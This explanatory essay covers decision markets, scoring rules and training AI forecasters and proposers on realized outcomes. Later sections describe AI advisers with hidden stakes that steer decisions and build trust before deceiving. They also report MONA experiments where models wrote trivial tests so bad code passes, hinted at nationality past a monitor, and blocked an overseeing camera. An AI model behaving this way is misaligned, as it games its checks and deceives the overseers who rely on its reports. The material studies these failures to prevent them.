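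Play money probably contributed to the high forecasts, as Optimism acknowledges. The prizes may also have encouraged long shots. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) shows that 10,000 OP went to the top 30 forecasters, ranked mainly by percentage profit. The winner started with 50 play tokens and made 395. Everyone below 30th place received nothing, so a forecaster who lost everything did no worse than one who finished 31st. A scoring rule that paid everyone for accuracy would have avoided this problem.

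The council was a weak comparison too. One member said the council had received a list of names without the usual details about how each project would spend the money, and had left some voting slots blank. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to follow its normal process. The member suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead, which would have shown whether the market did better than chance.

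### What the measure rewarded

Rocket Pool's zero came partly from a misunderstanding. It issues a token that people can deposit with other projects, and it planned to encourage such deposits on the Superchain, but the official measure counted only deposits with Rocket Pool itself. The human judges on the council made much the same mistake when they ranked Rocket Pool second.

Forecasters also predicted how much a project's TVL would rise with a grant, not how much more it would rise than without one. A project that was already growing could therefore win even if the grant added nothing. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the cutoff, where the fifth and sixth forecasts differed by less than 0.1%. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but after adjusting for each project's earlier growth, the effect was no longer statistically significant,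 though still positive. With 5 funded projects and 17 others, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

The measure also ignored how projects spent the money. In the discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic said the council had scored Beets poorly for using its grants inefficiently, yet Beets counted as the market's main success. Another commenter pointed out that TVL in dollars rises when the deposited assets rise in price, even if nobody deposits more.

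In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation ran a follow-up with a different question and real money. It ran two markets for each of four lending projects, one forecasting the project's total value locked (TVL) if it received a $100,000 grant and the other forecasting its TVL if it did not. The grant would go to the project with the largest difference between the two forecasts. Geer (2025), in *Case Study*, reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 and chose Morpho, whose TVL averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, 11.8% above expectations.

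This forecast was much better than the one Optimism got, but it covers only the funded case. Nobody saw what Morpho would have done without the grant, so the predicted difference between funding Morpho and not funding it, which decided the contest, remains untested. A project could exploit this by betting that it would do badly without funding, because if it wins, nobody can score those bets. Geer reports that insiders had more influence than the foundation expected.

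### Who gets paid for what

Both grant contests rewarded forecasters for accuracy but paid projects for being selected, so neither tested paying proposers for results. Optimism notes that paying for selection may have encouraged projects to manipulate the market.

MetaDAO's founders are rewarded for an outcome, the project's market value. MetaDAO's disclosure filing, published by Blockworks, describes a 2024 plan that releases 2% of the token supply to them for each $1 billion of market value, up to 10% at $5 billion. The tokens they receive would be worth $20 million in total at $1 billion and $500 million at $5 billion, so a fivefold increase in market value would bring 25 times the reward.

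This is far from the fixed share supported by Carroll's theorem, and it encourages gambling. A guaranteed value of $2 billion would earn the founders $80 million. A 40% chance of $5 billion, with nothing otherwise, is worth the same to token holders on average but would earn the founders an average of $200 million. MetaDAO was worth about $108 million in July 2026, so there has been little chance to observe the effects of this incentive.

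### The case for a gatekeeper

The August 2026 post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives a general reason why a proposer can profit without creating value. A failed attempt costs the proposer almost nothing, so it gains by holding up its plan's price whenever its private benefit exceeds what it overpays for the tokens that others sell. The plan's value matters only because it affects how much the proposer overpays.

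In the earlier case of a proposer that keeps the right not to do the promised work, the organization gets that work only if enough people bet against the proposal. In the post's figures, the proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. It holds the PASS price at 1.02 by buying tokens that would be worth 0.99 without delivery. If others sell it 4 million tokens, it loses $120,000 on them by not delivering, which is less than delivery would cost, so it takes the payment and skips the work. If others sell it 10 million, it would lose $300,000, so it delivers the partnership and the tokens become worth what it paid.

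A contract can't fix this if the proposal's terms leave delivery up to the proposer. The post concludes that a trusted reviewer must reject such terms, along with vague plans and threats, before trading begins. The author knows of no other defense that covers every attack, but doesn't claim that none exists.

This argument applies best to plans that do slight harm, so the Umbra case doesn't refute it. Few traders will risk much money over a loss of 1 or 2%, but the Umbra attacker tried to take nearly everything.

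Most of these organizations already have gatekeepers. Optimism's growth team recommended the projects in its contest, as Optimism explained beforehand. According to MetaDAO's filing, its markets make all decisions, but a group of key holders can remove or cancel proposals that can't otherwise run. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes the similar point that a few people may determine how a market is set up even when a routine vote approves its use.

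### Persuasion at the gate

If people must screen proposals, a proposer's expected reward depends on persuading them as well as on results. Suppose better writing raises a plan's chance of getting past the hospital's reviewers from 50% to 80%, and that the market would then adopt it. Under an outcome share, the better writing increases the proposer's expected reward by 60%, as much as raising the plan's chance of success from 30% to 48% would.

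The damage is smaller if the reviewers only check whether a plan names its suppliers, commits the proposer to deliver and contains no threat, and don't have to predict whether it will work. A proposer will find it harder to persuade them to overlook a missing signature than to dismiss a doubt about the plan's prospects. But judging whether a term is abusive still takes discretion, and a rejected proposal produces neither a price nor a result that could expose a mistake. To check for mistakes, the hospital could have a second group review a random sample of the rejections without seeing the first group's reasons. Sending some rejected plans to the market wouldn't settle whether the rejections were right, because the reviewers are there to catch plans that the market misprices.

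Another option is to require proposers to hold tokens. Spark's *Decentralizing Decision Markets on Idea Coins* is a draft plan for a platform where only Spark can currently open markets. It would let anyone submit a proposal after holding 50,000 of a particular token for three days. Proposers could not get around this rule by being persuasive, but they would need only money and patience to meet it, not a good plan. The Umbra attacker, for example, had $135,000 to spend and would probably have been willing to wait three days.

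An entry cost will matter more with AI proposers, because they can write proposals almost for free. According to the gatekeeper post, if submission costs almost nothing, attackers should already be submitting anything with a chance of passing. So far, AI proposers appear in this record mainly as intended customers. Umia, a newer platform modeled on MetaDAO, advertises itself to "agentic ventures", but Blockworks Research found in July 2026 that it had not yet published a confirmed fundraising.

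## Proposers that care which plan is adopted

Most theorems about honest forecasting assume that a proposer wants only its score. The Umbra attacker, however, wanted the treasury. A vendor may build an AI adviser to sell its own software, and a consultant may hope for more work from one plan than from another. In such cases, the score has to outweigh whatever else the proposer gains from the decision.

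### What honest advice costs

Suppose the hospital's adviser gains 0.3 from outside whenever the hospital adopts plan B. The hospital pays it *k* times 2*qy* − *q*², the rule that rewards both a good recommendation and an honest forecast. If the adviser recommends plan A, it expects 0.25*k*. If it recommends B and forecasts B honestly, it expects 0.0625*k* + 0.3. Honest advice therefore earns the adviser more only when 0.1875*k* is greater than 0.3, so *k* must be above 1.6.

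For an outside stake *D* and plans with chances *p*(A) and *p*(B), the condition is

*k* > *D*/(*p*(A)² − *p*(B)²).

The required payment rises in proportion to the stake and falls as the plans differ more:

| True chances of A and B | Hospital's loss if it adopts B | Least *k*, stake of 0.3 | Least *k*, stake of 3 | Least *k*, stake of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 25 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
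| 0.5 and 0.4 | 10 | 3.3 | 33 | 333 |
| 0.5 and 0.49 | 1 | 30 | 303 | 3,030 |

With the original plans and a stake of 0.3, the hospital pays an average of 0.4 to avoid losing 25. With a stake of 30 it would have to pay 40, so it would do better to put up with the bad advice or find another adviser. Close plans need the largest payments, but bad advice about them also does the least harm. A hospital that fixes *k* in advance can accept that the adviser will sometimes sway the choice between close plans.

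Checking past forecasts won't reveal the problem, because the adviser does best by forecasting the adopted plan honestly. Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove a proposer's stake in which plan is adopted. Against an honest rival, a proposer can get B adopted by claiming 0.51. It loses about 0.135 under the quadratic score but gains 0.3 from B's adoption.

### Deducting a known stake

If the hospital knows the proposer's stake in the decision, it can subtract that amount from the proposer's reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) calls this a compensation rule. Boutilier's 2011 working paper gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the hall is booked. The mayor can pay the forecaster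 by an ordinary proper scoring rule and deduct the value of the kickback whenever she books the hall. The forecaster's total is then just the proper score, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly.

Boutilier proves that every payment that keeps such an expert honest is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision taken. The mayor only has to promise to deduct what the expert gains from whichever venue she picks, without saying how much rain would make her choose the indoor one.

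In the hospital example, the deduction would be 0.3 whenever the hospital adopted B, so the adviser would recommend A at any positive *k*. But the deduction removes only the adviser's outside stake. Boutilier assumes that everyone learns whether it rained, regardless of where the ceremony takes place, while the hospital sees only the adopted plan's result. If the hospital applied the deduction to the quadratic score, the adviser would still have an incentive to favour predictable plans.

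A deduction can also leave an expert expecting to lose money, and the expert may then refuse to forecast. To ensure that no expert does better by staying silent, the approver has to bring the expert's total up to what the expert's favorite decision would have been worth to them. Boutilier concludes that approvers should look for experts whose interests match theirs, whose stakes are small, or who can't decline. An employer can require a forecast from staff, and a hospital can usually require one from an AI system it runs.

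### Stakes the approver doesn't know

More often the hospital knows the expert's stake in each decision only to within some error δ. Boutilier shows that the expert can then gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if the hospital estimates every stake in the same way, such as always using the midpoint of the possible range.

This also limits how far the expert will shift the forecast. Suppose a hospital decides whether to open an extra ward based on an expert's forecast of the chance of a severe flu season. If lying can gain the expert at most 0.02, and the quadratic score lowers the expected payment by 2*x*² for an error of *x*, the expert won't shift the forecast by more than 0.1. Quadrupling the payment cuts that to 0.05. The lie can change the decision only when the true chance is near the threshold for opening the ward, where the two choices are almost equally good. Boutilier therefore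 suggests a score that punishes errors most heavily around such thresholds.

A hospital that asks a proposer only for a forecast can at best keep the lies small. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, considers a manager who privately knows both the chance of high demand and her stake, which is what she gains if the business expands. If two different stakes are possible at every forecast, any rule that asks only for the forecast and makes honesty optimal for every manager must ignore the forecast when deciding whether to expand. Suppose the firm deducts 0.3 from her pay if it approves the expansion, but her stake is 0.5. She still gains 0.2 from approval, so if her honest forecast is just below the approval threshold, she can report one just above it and lose almost nothing.

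Cowgill's solution is to ask the manager for her stake as well as her forecast. In the main example, the firm gains 1 from expanding if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. The manager's stake can be anything from −1 to 1, and her forecast is the probability that demand will be high. The firm expands when her stated stake and forecast add up to at least 1, and she pays the firm 1 if demand then turns out low. With a true stake θ and forecast *p*, she expects θ − (1 − *p*) from expansion. This is at least 0 exactly when θ + *p* is at least 1, so she has no reason to lie about either number.

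This contract is a good deal for a firm that cares about money, but less so for a hospital. A manager with a stake of 0.95 can get an expansion approved when the chance of high demand is only 0.1. The firm expects to lose 0.8 on the expansion and collect 0.9 from her. A hospital using the same contract would let a vendor buy approval for a plan that would probably fail its patients. Like Boutilier, Cowgill assumes that the firm sees demand whether or not it expands.

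Private stakes remain harmful even when they are small. In Cowgill's model, the benefit of learning the manager's stake scales with the two-thirds power of the range of possible stakes, so reducing the range to an eighth of its size still leaves about a quarter of the benefit.

Sometimes the approver can't change the payment because someone else designed the score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the approver can raise the bar instead. Suppose the hospital wants to approve plans with at least a 0.4 chance of success, approval is worth 0.09 to the proposer, and the penalty for a false forecast is the square of the gap between the claimed chance and the true one. A proposer whose plan has a 0.4 chance would exaggerate as far as 0.7, since 0.3² = 0.09, so the hospital sets the bar at 0.7. A proposer whose plan has a 0.35 chance would lose 0.1225 by claiming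 0.7, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't make the claim. One whose plan has a 0.5 chance would lose only 0.04, so it does.

The hospital approves exactly the plans it wanted, but every plan with a chance of success between 0.4 and 0.7 now comes with the same forecast, which makes those forecasts useless for planning staff rotas. If approval is worth more than 0.36 to the proposer, the penalty for falsely claiming certainty is too small to deter someone with a weak plan, and no approval bar works. The method also needs a score for rejected plans, and the hospital has to know what approval is worth to the proposer.

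Asking several advisers can reduce the damage. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a city that spends on flood barriers in proportion to its advisers' average forecast of a hurricane. Some advisers have ties to construction firms, and others own land that a barrier would spoil. No payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out distortion. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the worst-case distortion under the best scheme is

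(total stake/budget) × (slope²/number of advisers),

where the slope measures how strongly spending responds to the average forecast. The city can pay more, respond less, or ask more people. If the stakes come from bribes, a large enough budget can stop manipulation completely, because a rational briber gives up once bribing costs more than it gains.

Adding advisers helps only if their total stake stays the same. Ten copies of one AI model that all favor the same plan have ten times the total stake of one copy, which cancels the benefit of asking ten.

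### Forecasters who can affect the result

A proposer may also be able to affect whether a plan works. If it has forecast a 0.25 chance of success under the quadratic score, it receives 0.875 if the plan fails and −0.125 if the plan succeeds. That full-point difference gives it a reason to make sure the plan fails. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the examples of a market on terrorist attacks that encourages terrorism and a company's market on a product launch that encourages sabotage.

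The rule 2*qy* − *q*² avoids this for a single adviser, who always earns 2*q* more if the plan succeeds than if it fails. But a market pays each trader for the change they make to the forecast. Under the same rule, a trader who lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 gains about 0.19 if the plan fails and loses about 0.31 if it succeeds, so sabotaging a plan that would have succeeded earns them 0.5 more. The hospital could pay every trader for the whole forecast instead of the change, but ten traders would then cost up to ten times as much. Shi and colleagues prove that some overpayment of this kind is unavoidable. In the worst case with *n* forecasters, a scheme that never rewards harmful actions costs roughly *n* times as much as one that sometimes does.

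Later work finds that the danger depends on how much the action itself benefits or burdens the person taking it. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. If hard work leaves them better off, apart from the bets, by an amount within a certain range, both work hard and trade honestly. If it leaves them worse off by an amount within a certain range, both slack off but still trade honestly, so the market's prediction is accurate even though neither works hard. The danger arises when hard work leaves them neither better nor worse off, because the bets can then determine how hard they work.

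Traders may also cooperate. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and their votes settle the outcome. If Bob's chance of trading is low enough, Alice's price reflects the result she expects. Otherwise she sets a price that lets them split a profit. In one example with quadratic scoring, a chance of about 5% that Bob would trade was enough to produce collusion. Like the employees, an AI proposer that also carries out its plan can influence the outcome it is rewarded for, which is a reason to give the work to a separate agent, as in Drexler's model.

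### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can affect a plan's success without anyone doing anything underhand. Conditional forecasts, as in the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, remove this effect only if it works entirely through the choice of plan. Suppose instead that the hospital's staff read the forecast for plan B, and a low number discourages them. Let the true chance of success be

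0.2 + 0.2 × (the published forecast).

The honest forecast is 0.25, because publishing 0.25 makes the chance 0.25. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point and uses it as the standard of honesty.

The quadratic score rewards the proposer for understating the plan's chance of success. A forecast of about 0.17 lowers the true chance to 0.23, which makes failure easier to predict and raises the expected score from 0.625 to 0.633. Under 2*qy* − *q*², the best report is about 0.33, which raises the true chance to 0.27. Both forecasts are wrong, but the second score at least rewards the proposer for encouraging the staff.

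Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast where some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if the way forecasts affect events varies smoothly and somewhat randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

How far a forecast strays from the true probabilities depends on how much it influences the outcome. With two outcomes and a known limit on that influence, a designer can choose a score that keeps the error as small as desired. But that score has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can reduce the error below a minimum that grows with the forecast's influence. In simulations with five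 outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the average error was 0.10, measured as the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities.

Honesty may not be enough either. In their example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected quadratic score of 0.82, so a newspaper that only maximizes its score has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run much less likely.

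One remedy is to change what the forecaster optimizes. A trainer can treat the true chance as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the chance and repeat. In the hospital example, a first forecast of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.3. Forecasting 0.3 produces 0.26, forecasting 0.26 produces 0.252, and the forecasts settle at the honest value of 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind reach honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and that markets come close when each trader is small.

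Boeken and colleagues instead score a forecast by an unbiased estimate of the gap between it and the true probabilities. Suppose the forecast probability is *q*, and two similar wards carry out the plan independently, with results *y*₁ and *y*₂. The penalty (*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂) averages out to the squared gap between *q* and the true probability, so a correct forecast has an average penalty of zero however unpredictable the plan's result is. The forecaster then has no reason to make the result more predictable. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

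### What an AI proposer might care about

The condition *k* > 1.6 makes sense for a consultant, who values a payment and an outside gain in the same currency. A trained model may not value its score that way. The score shaped its habits during training, but a deployed model often receives no score, and promising it a larger one may have no effect. The model's stake in the plan, if it has one, is whatever training inclined it to bring about. Nobody specified that stake, so there is no obvious number to deduct.

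Evidence on whether models have stable preferences is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more consistently, and some rankings put AI systems above people. But in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers about cultural values changed greatly with the question's format. No real decision depended on the answers in either study, so neither shows a preference strong enough to distort advice.

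Kanke found that models forecast their own experiments about as well as fresh copies did. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the experiments would run anyway, so the models had nothing to gain by overselling them. Copies could also share a stake in which plan is adopted, such as the favoritism towards their own text that Della Penna warns about in AI judges.

In the optimistic case, a designer can build proposers that have very little stake in which plan is adopted. A model that answers one question, keeps no memory and gets its score within a week has no obvious way to benefit from what a plan does two years later. Its training also never rewarded it for caring about those effects. This is much of the appeal of "oracle AI", a system that makes forecasts but pursues no goals of its own.

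A narrow proposer could still learn to steer for the sake of its score. Hudson lists several ways this might happen even if training never deliberately rewards it. A model that searches for the forecast with the highest expected score would find the manipulative ones. Developers who keep whichever models forecast best may select the ones that steer. A model trained on historical data, where its forecasts couldn't affect anything, may behave differently once they can. A commenter on the LessWrong post *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* raises the possibility that a model trained against steering learns to avoid it only in its training scenarios, but considers that a somewhat unnatural way to generalize.

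In the pessimistic case, the adviser has large goals. At *k* = 1.6, its reward can never exceed 1.6, but the value it places on the future may have no such limit. It could give up every reward it will ever receive and still gain by its own values. It would also have good reason to advise honestly on many small decisions so that the hospital trusts it on an important one. A long record of honest routine advice is therefore weak evidence that its advice on a grave decision will be honest.

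Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* analyzes such a trader, who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about losing money. Their remedy is to limit how far a trader can move the price. Di and colleagues note that honest traders may then be unable to reveal everything they know. A hospital could similarly limit how much any one proposer's report can change its decision. This seems right whenever a proposer's stake in the decision could be large, because scoring works only on proposers whose stakes are small compared with the score.

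### Signs of a stake

The simplest sign that a proposer cares which plan is adopted is a run of errors that favor one kind of plan. If an adviser's forecasts are too high for one vendor's plans and accurate for everyone else's, the adviser probably gains something when that vendor wins the competition. Smaller biases take longer to detect. For plans that work about half the time, 100 results are just enough to notice an exaggeration of 0.1, and an exaggeration of 0.05 takes about 400. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the number of results needed always grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration.

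They also identify a quicker sign of exaggeration. When a forecast must reach a set bar for its plan to be approved, many forecasts will sit exactly on the bar, which honest forecasts of varied plans would not do. Even if several proposers all raise their forecasts by the same amount, so that comparing the forecasts doesn't expose the exaggeration, the cluster at the bar is still visible.

Neither check catches an adviser that understates the value of plans it wants rejected, because rejected plans produce no results. To catch this, the hospital needs to pilot some plans or adopt some at random. It can also resubmit the same plan under a different vendor's name and see whether the recommendation changes.

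Another test is to vary the payment. If the adviser recommends B when *k* is 1.5 and A when *k* is 1.7, its stake in B is between about 0.28 and 0.32, and the hospital can start deducting it. If no payment changes the recommendation, the adviser may believe that B is better, or it may not care about the payment. A small trial of B can show whether it is better.

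## Training AI proposers on realized outcomes

A consultant reads a payment rule and works out how to respond, but a model in training doesn't have to understand the rule, because the learning algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The effect of a reward therefore depends on how the algorithm processes it and what the algorithm does when a rejected plan has no reward.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 1 to every reward doesn't affect training.

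This processing can also undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. After subtracting the group's mean reward, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 0.9 chance of happening and the model answers twice, once with 0.9 and once with 1.0. Under the Brier score, the forecast of 1.0 does better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so it does worse on average. After the division, the two differences are the same size. Because the forecast of 1.0 does better nine times in ten, training then favors it over the accurate forecast of 0.9.

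In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that with standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9%, though the model sometimes mixed languages or wrote gibberish until they added penalties for it.

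### Rewards for rejected plans

Suppose a model writes eight plans and the hospital adopts one. If the algorithm records a reward of zero for the other seven, the group's average is an eighth of the adopted plan's reward, so the adopted plan is above average whenever its reward is positive. Training then teaches the model to write plans that get selected, because it reinforces a poor plan that earned 0.1 and discourages seven rejected plans that might have earned 0.6.

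Dropping the rejected plans is less harmful but still distorts training. A dropped plan doesn't change the model, which is the same as giving it exactly the average reward of the adopted plans. If a plan has a chance *d* of adoption and a value *v*, and the adopted plans average *b*, training reinforces it in proportion to

*d*(*v* − *b*).

When *d* is close to zero, so is the whole expression. If approvers always refuse a plan, training neither reinforces nor discourages it, however good or bad it is, because the model learns only from plans they approve.

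The designer can instead choose a baseline, a reward that stands in for the missing result. The table gives the average reward for the two kinds of plan from an earlier example and for a third kind that nobody would adopt, assuming that the model writes the first two equally often.

| Reward for a rejected plan | Adopted 90% of the time, works 30% | Adopted 40% of the time, works 60% | Never adopted |
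| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0 |
| None (equivalent to 0.39) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Result of the plan adopted instead, averaging 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fixed reward of 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With zero, training favors the plan that is easier to argue for, and with 0.7 it favors plans that nobody would adopt. The third row is the common share described earlier, in which every proposer is rewarded for whatever the hospital ends up doing. Persuading the hospital then raises a proposer's reward only if its plan is better than the alternative. The drawback is noise, because most of the model's rewards come from other proposers' plans.

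Researchers who train forecasters face a small version of this choice when they decide how to score a model's failure to answer. Turtel and colleagues gave such failures the worst possible score. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, gave them a fixed reward of 0.55, below the 0.75 that a forecast of 50% always earns. The share of questions that their model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

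### Separate rewards for the plan and the forecast

A proposer that writes both a plan and a forecast needs a separate reward for each. If the forecast's score applies to the whole output, training also changes how the model plans. Accuracy scores favor predictable plans, so the model would drift towards plans that predictably fail, even if the hospital adopted every plan.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies the forecast's score to everything the model writes. This is harmless there because someone else supplies the question and the model writes only its reasoning and a probability. A designer training proposers could instead apply the plan's result to the plan's text and the accuracy score to the forecast's text, or train a separate model for each task.

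The other option is the rule 2*qy* − *q*², which rewards both a good plan and an honest forecast. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this formula in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, though for answers rather than plans. The model had to name, for example, Ukraine's next prime minister and state the probability *q* that the name was right.

The rule's weakness with unlikely successes appeared in training. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of only 0.0025, so training did little to encourage such answers. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added a reward of 1 for any correct answer, equivalent to the free share suggested earlier for the hospital's adviser. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

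### Models trained on real events

Several groups have trained language models on questions about real events whose outcomes are known. The table compares three of these efforts using the Brier penalty, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Each group used different test questions, so only changes within a row are comparable.

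Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a training recipe from an AI company.

| Work | Model | Training questions | Reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | Brier | 0.215 to 0.190 | 0.089 to 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 32B | 5,120 | Logarithmic | 0.247 to 0.179 | 0.218 to 0.104 |
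| Thinking Machines | GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | Brier | 0.205 to 0.153 | – |

The 2025 model was trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and 100,000 generated ones. Its final figures combine seven forecasts per question. On the same test, OpenAI's o1 had a penalty of 0.202. Polymarket's prices had a penalty of 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the original gap between the model and the market.

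Better evidence helps training as well as forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. On a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training raised the score by only 3 points.

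Afifi and colleagues went further and let the model do its own searches during training, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it searched less. They emphasize that it beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a penalty of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). But both penalties are slightly worse than answering 50% to all 265 test questions would earn, and the market's penalty was 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those with nearly settled market odds. Still, the result is better evidence that training improves calibration than that it produces a useful forecaster.

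These projects mostly train on past events and hide later news from the model. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses live events instead. Each evening the model answers questions that should resolve the next day, and the system stores the answers until it can add the rewards. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

Han and colleagues drop any question whose answer hasn't appeared. That is reasonable for a question about the temperature in Dallas, because the forecast doesn't affect whether a website publishes the reading. But a proposer's report affects whether its plan produces a result.

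### Forecasts that depend on a choice

None of this event-forecasting work trains models on forecasts that are conditional on a choice. The forecasts didn't affect the events, so the algorithm could score every forecast in a group. A model can do well on such questions without ever having had an incentive to steer anyone.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, note that real-world questions usually can't test such forecasts because only one history happens, so they use the strategy game Freeciv. They copy a saved game, switch one civilization to a republic or give it 500 gold, and play on to see what happens. So far they have used this method to test models, but it could also supply a training reward for every option.

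They also suggest replaying the same position many times and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. This would be less noisy than scoring against a single outcome, which rewards an overconfident forecast whenever it happens to be right. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model based on a single outcome can also teach it to rationalize that outcome.

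Some related models learn to predict the results of actions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models with access to records of past experiments ranked untried changes more accurately in all five test environments. *Software World Models* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on the results of software actions.

According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), such records are enough only if they meet the conditions described earlier for hospital records, which are overlap and no unrecorded reasons behind the choices. *ActTime* (2026) found that accuracy about what happened, accuracy about alternative actions and the quality of the resulting decisions are related but not interchangeable. A good record on Polymarket is therefore only weak evidence that a model would give the hospital good advice.

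If the hospital did train on its own choices, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would remove the reward for steering, as Hudson's zero-sum payment does. Suppose eight copies of a model each forecast both plans, the hospital adopts one, and the algorithm scores all eight forecasts of that plan. Each copy's adjusted reward is its own score minus the group's average. That equals seven-eighths of Hudson's payment, which is the copy's score minus the average of the other seven.

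This works only if all eight copies share one decision. If a simulator gives each copy its own hospital, a copy that steers its hospital to plan B scores higher than an honest copy, so training rewards the steering.

### The case for rewarding foresight instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that rewarding results has a more basic problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps for later rewards, so it can teach a strategy that earns a high reward for reasons no overseer understands. Some of these strategies are brilliant, like the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. Others exploit a flaw in the reward, and an overseer may be unable to tell the difference.

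Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes that credit. Let *r*(*t*) be the immediate reward for step *t*, and *a*(*t*) an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary training chooses each step to maximize

*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + *r*(*t* + 2) + …,

while MONA maximizes only

*r*(*t*) + *a*(*t*).

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer judges each step worthwhile in advance. It gets no reward from setting up a trick that succeeds later.

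Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so that bad code would pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.
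- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality noticed almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the results.
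- **Blocking a camera.** An agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes.

The first setting resembles one where a proposer sets its own pass mark and is rewarded for passing. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the programming model started with a prompt to write bad code, so the results are better evidence that the problem can arise than of how often it does.

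The most relevant result for outcome rewards comes from a variation on the loan task. The overseer let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and rewarded the rewriting according to the result, instead of judging the rewritten application in advance. The hints about nationality then reappeared in the rewritten applications. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a step seems good, not on what it leads to. They therefore consider foresight safer than the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues used.

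That conclusion applies more strongly to plans than to forecasts. The loan model's text influenced the decision that determined its reward. If nobody acts on a forecast of an election or a flu season, the forecast's text cannot improve its score in this way.

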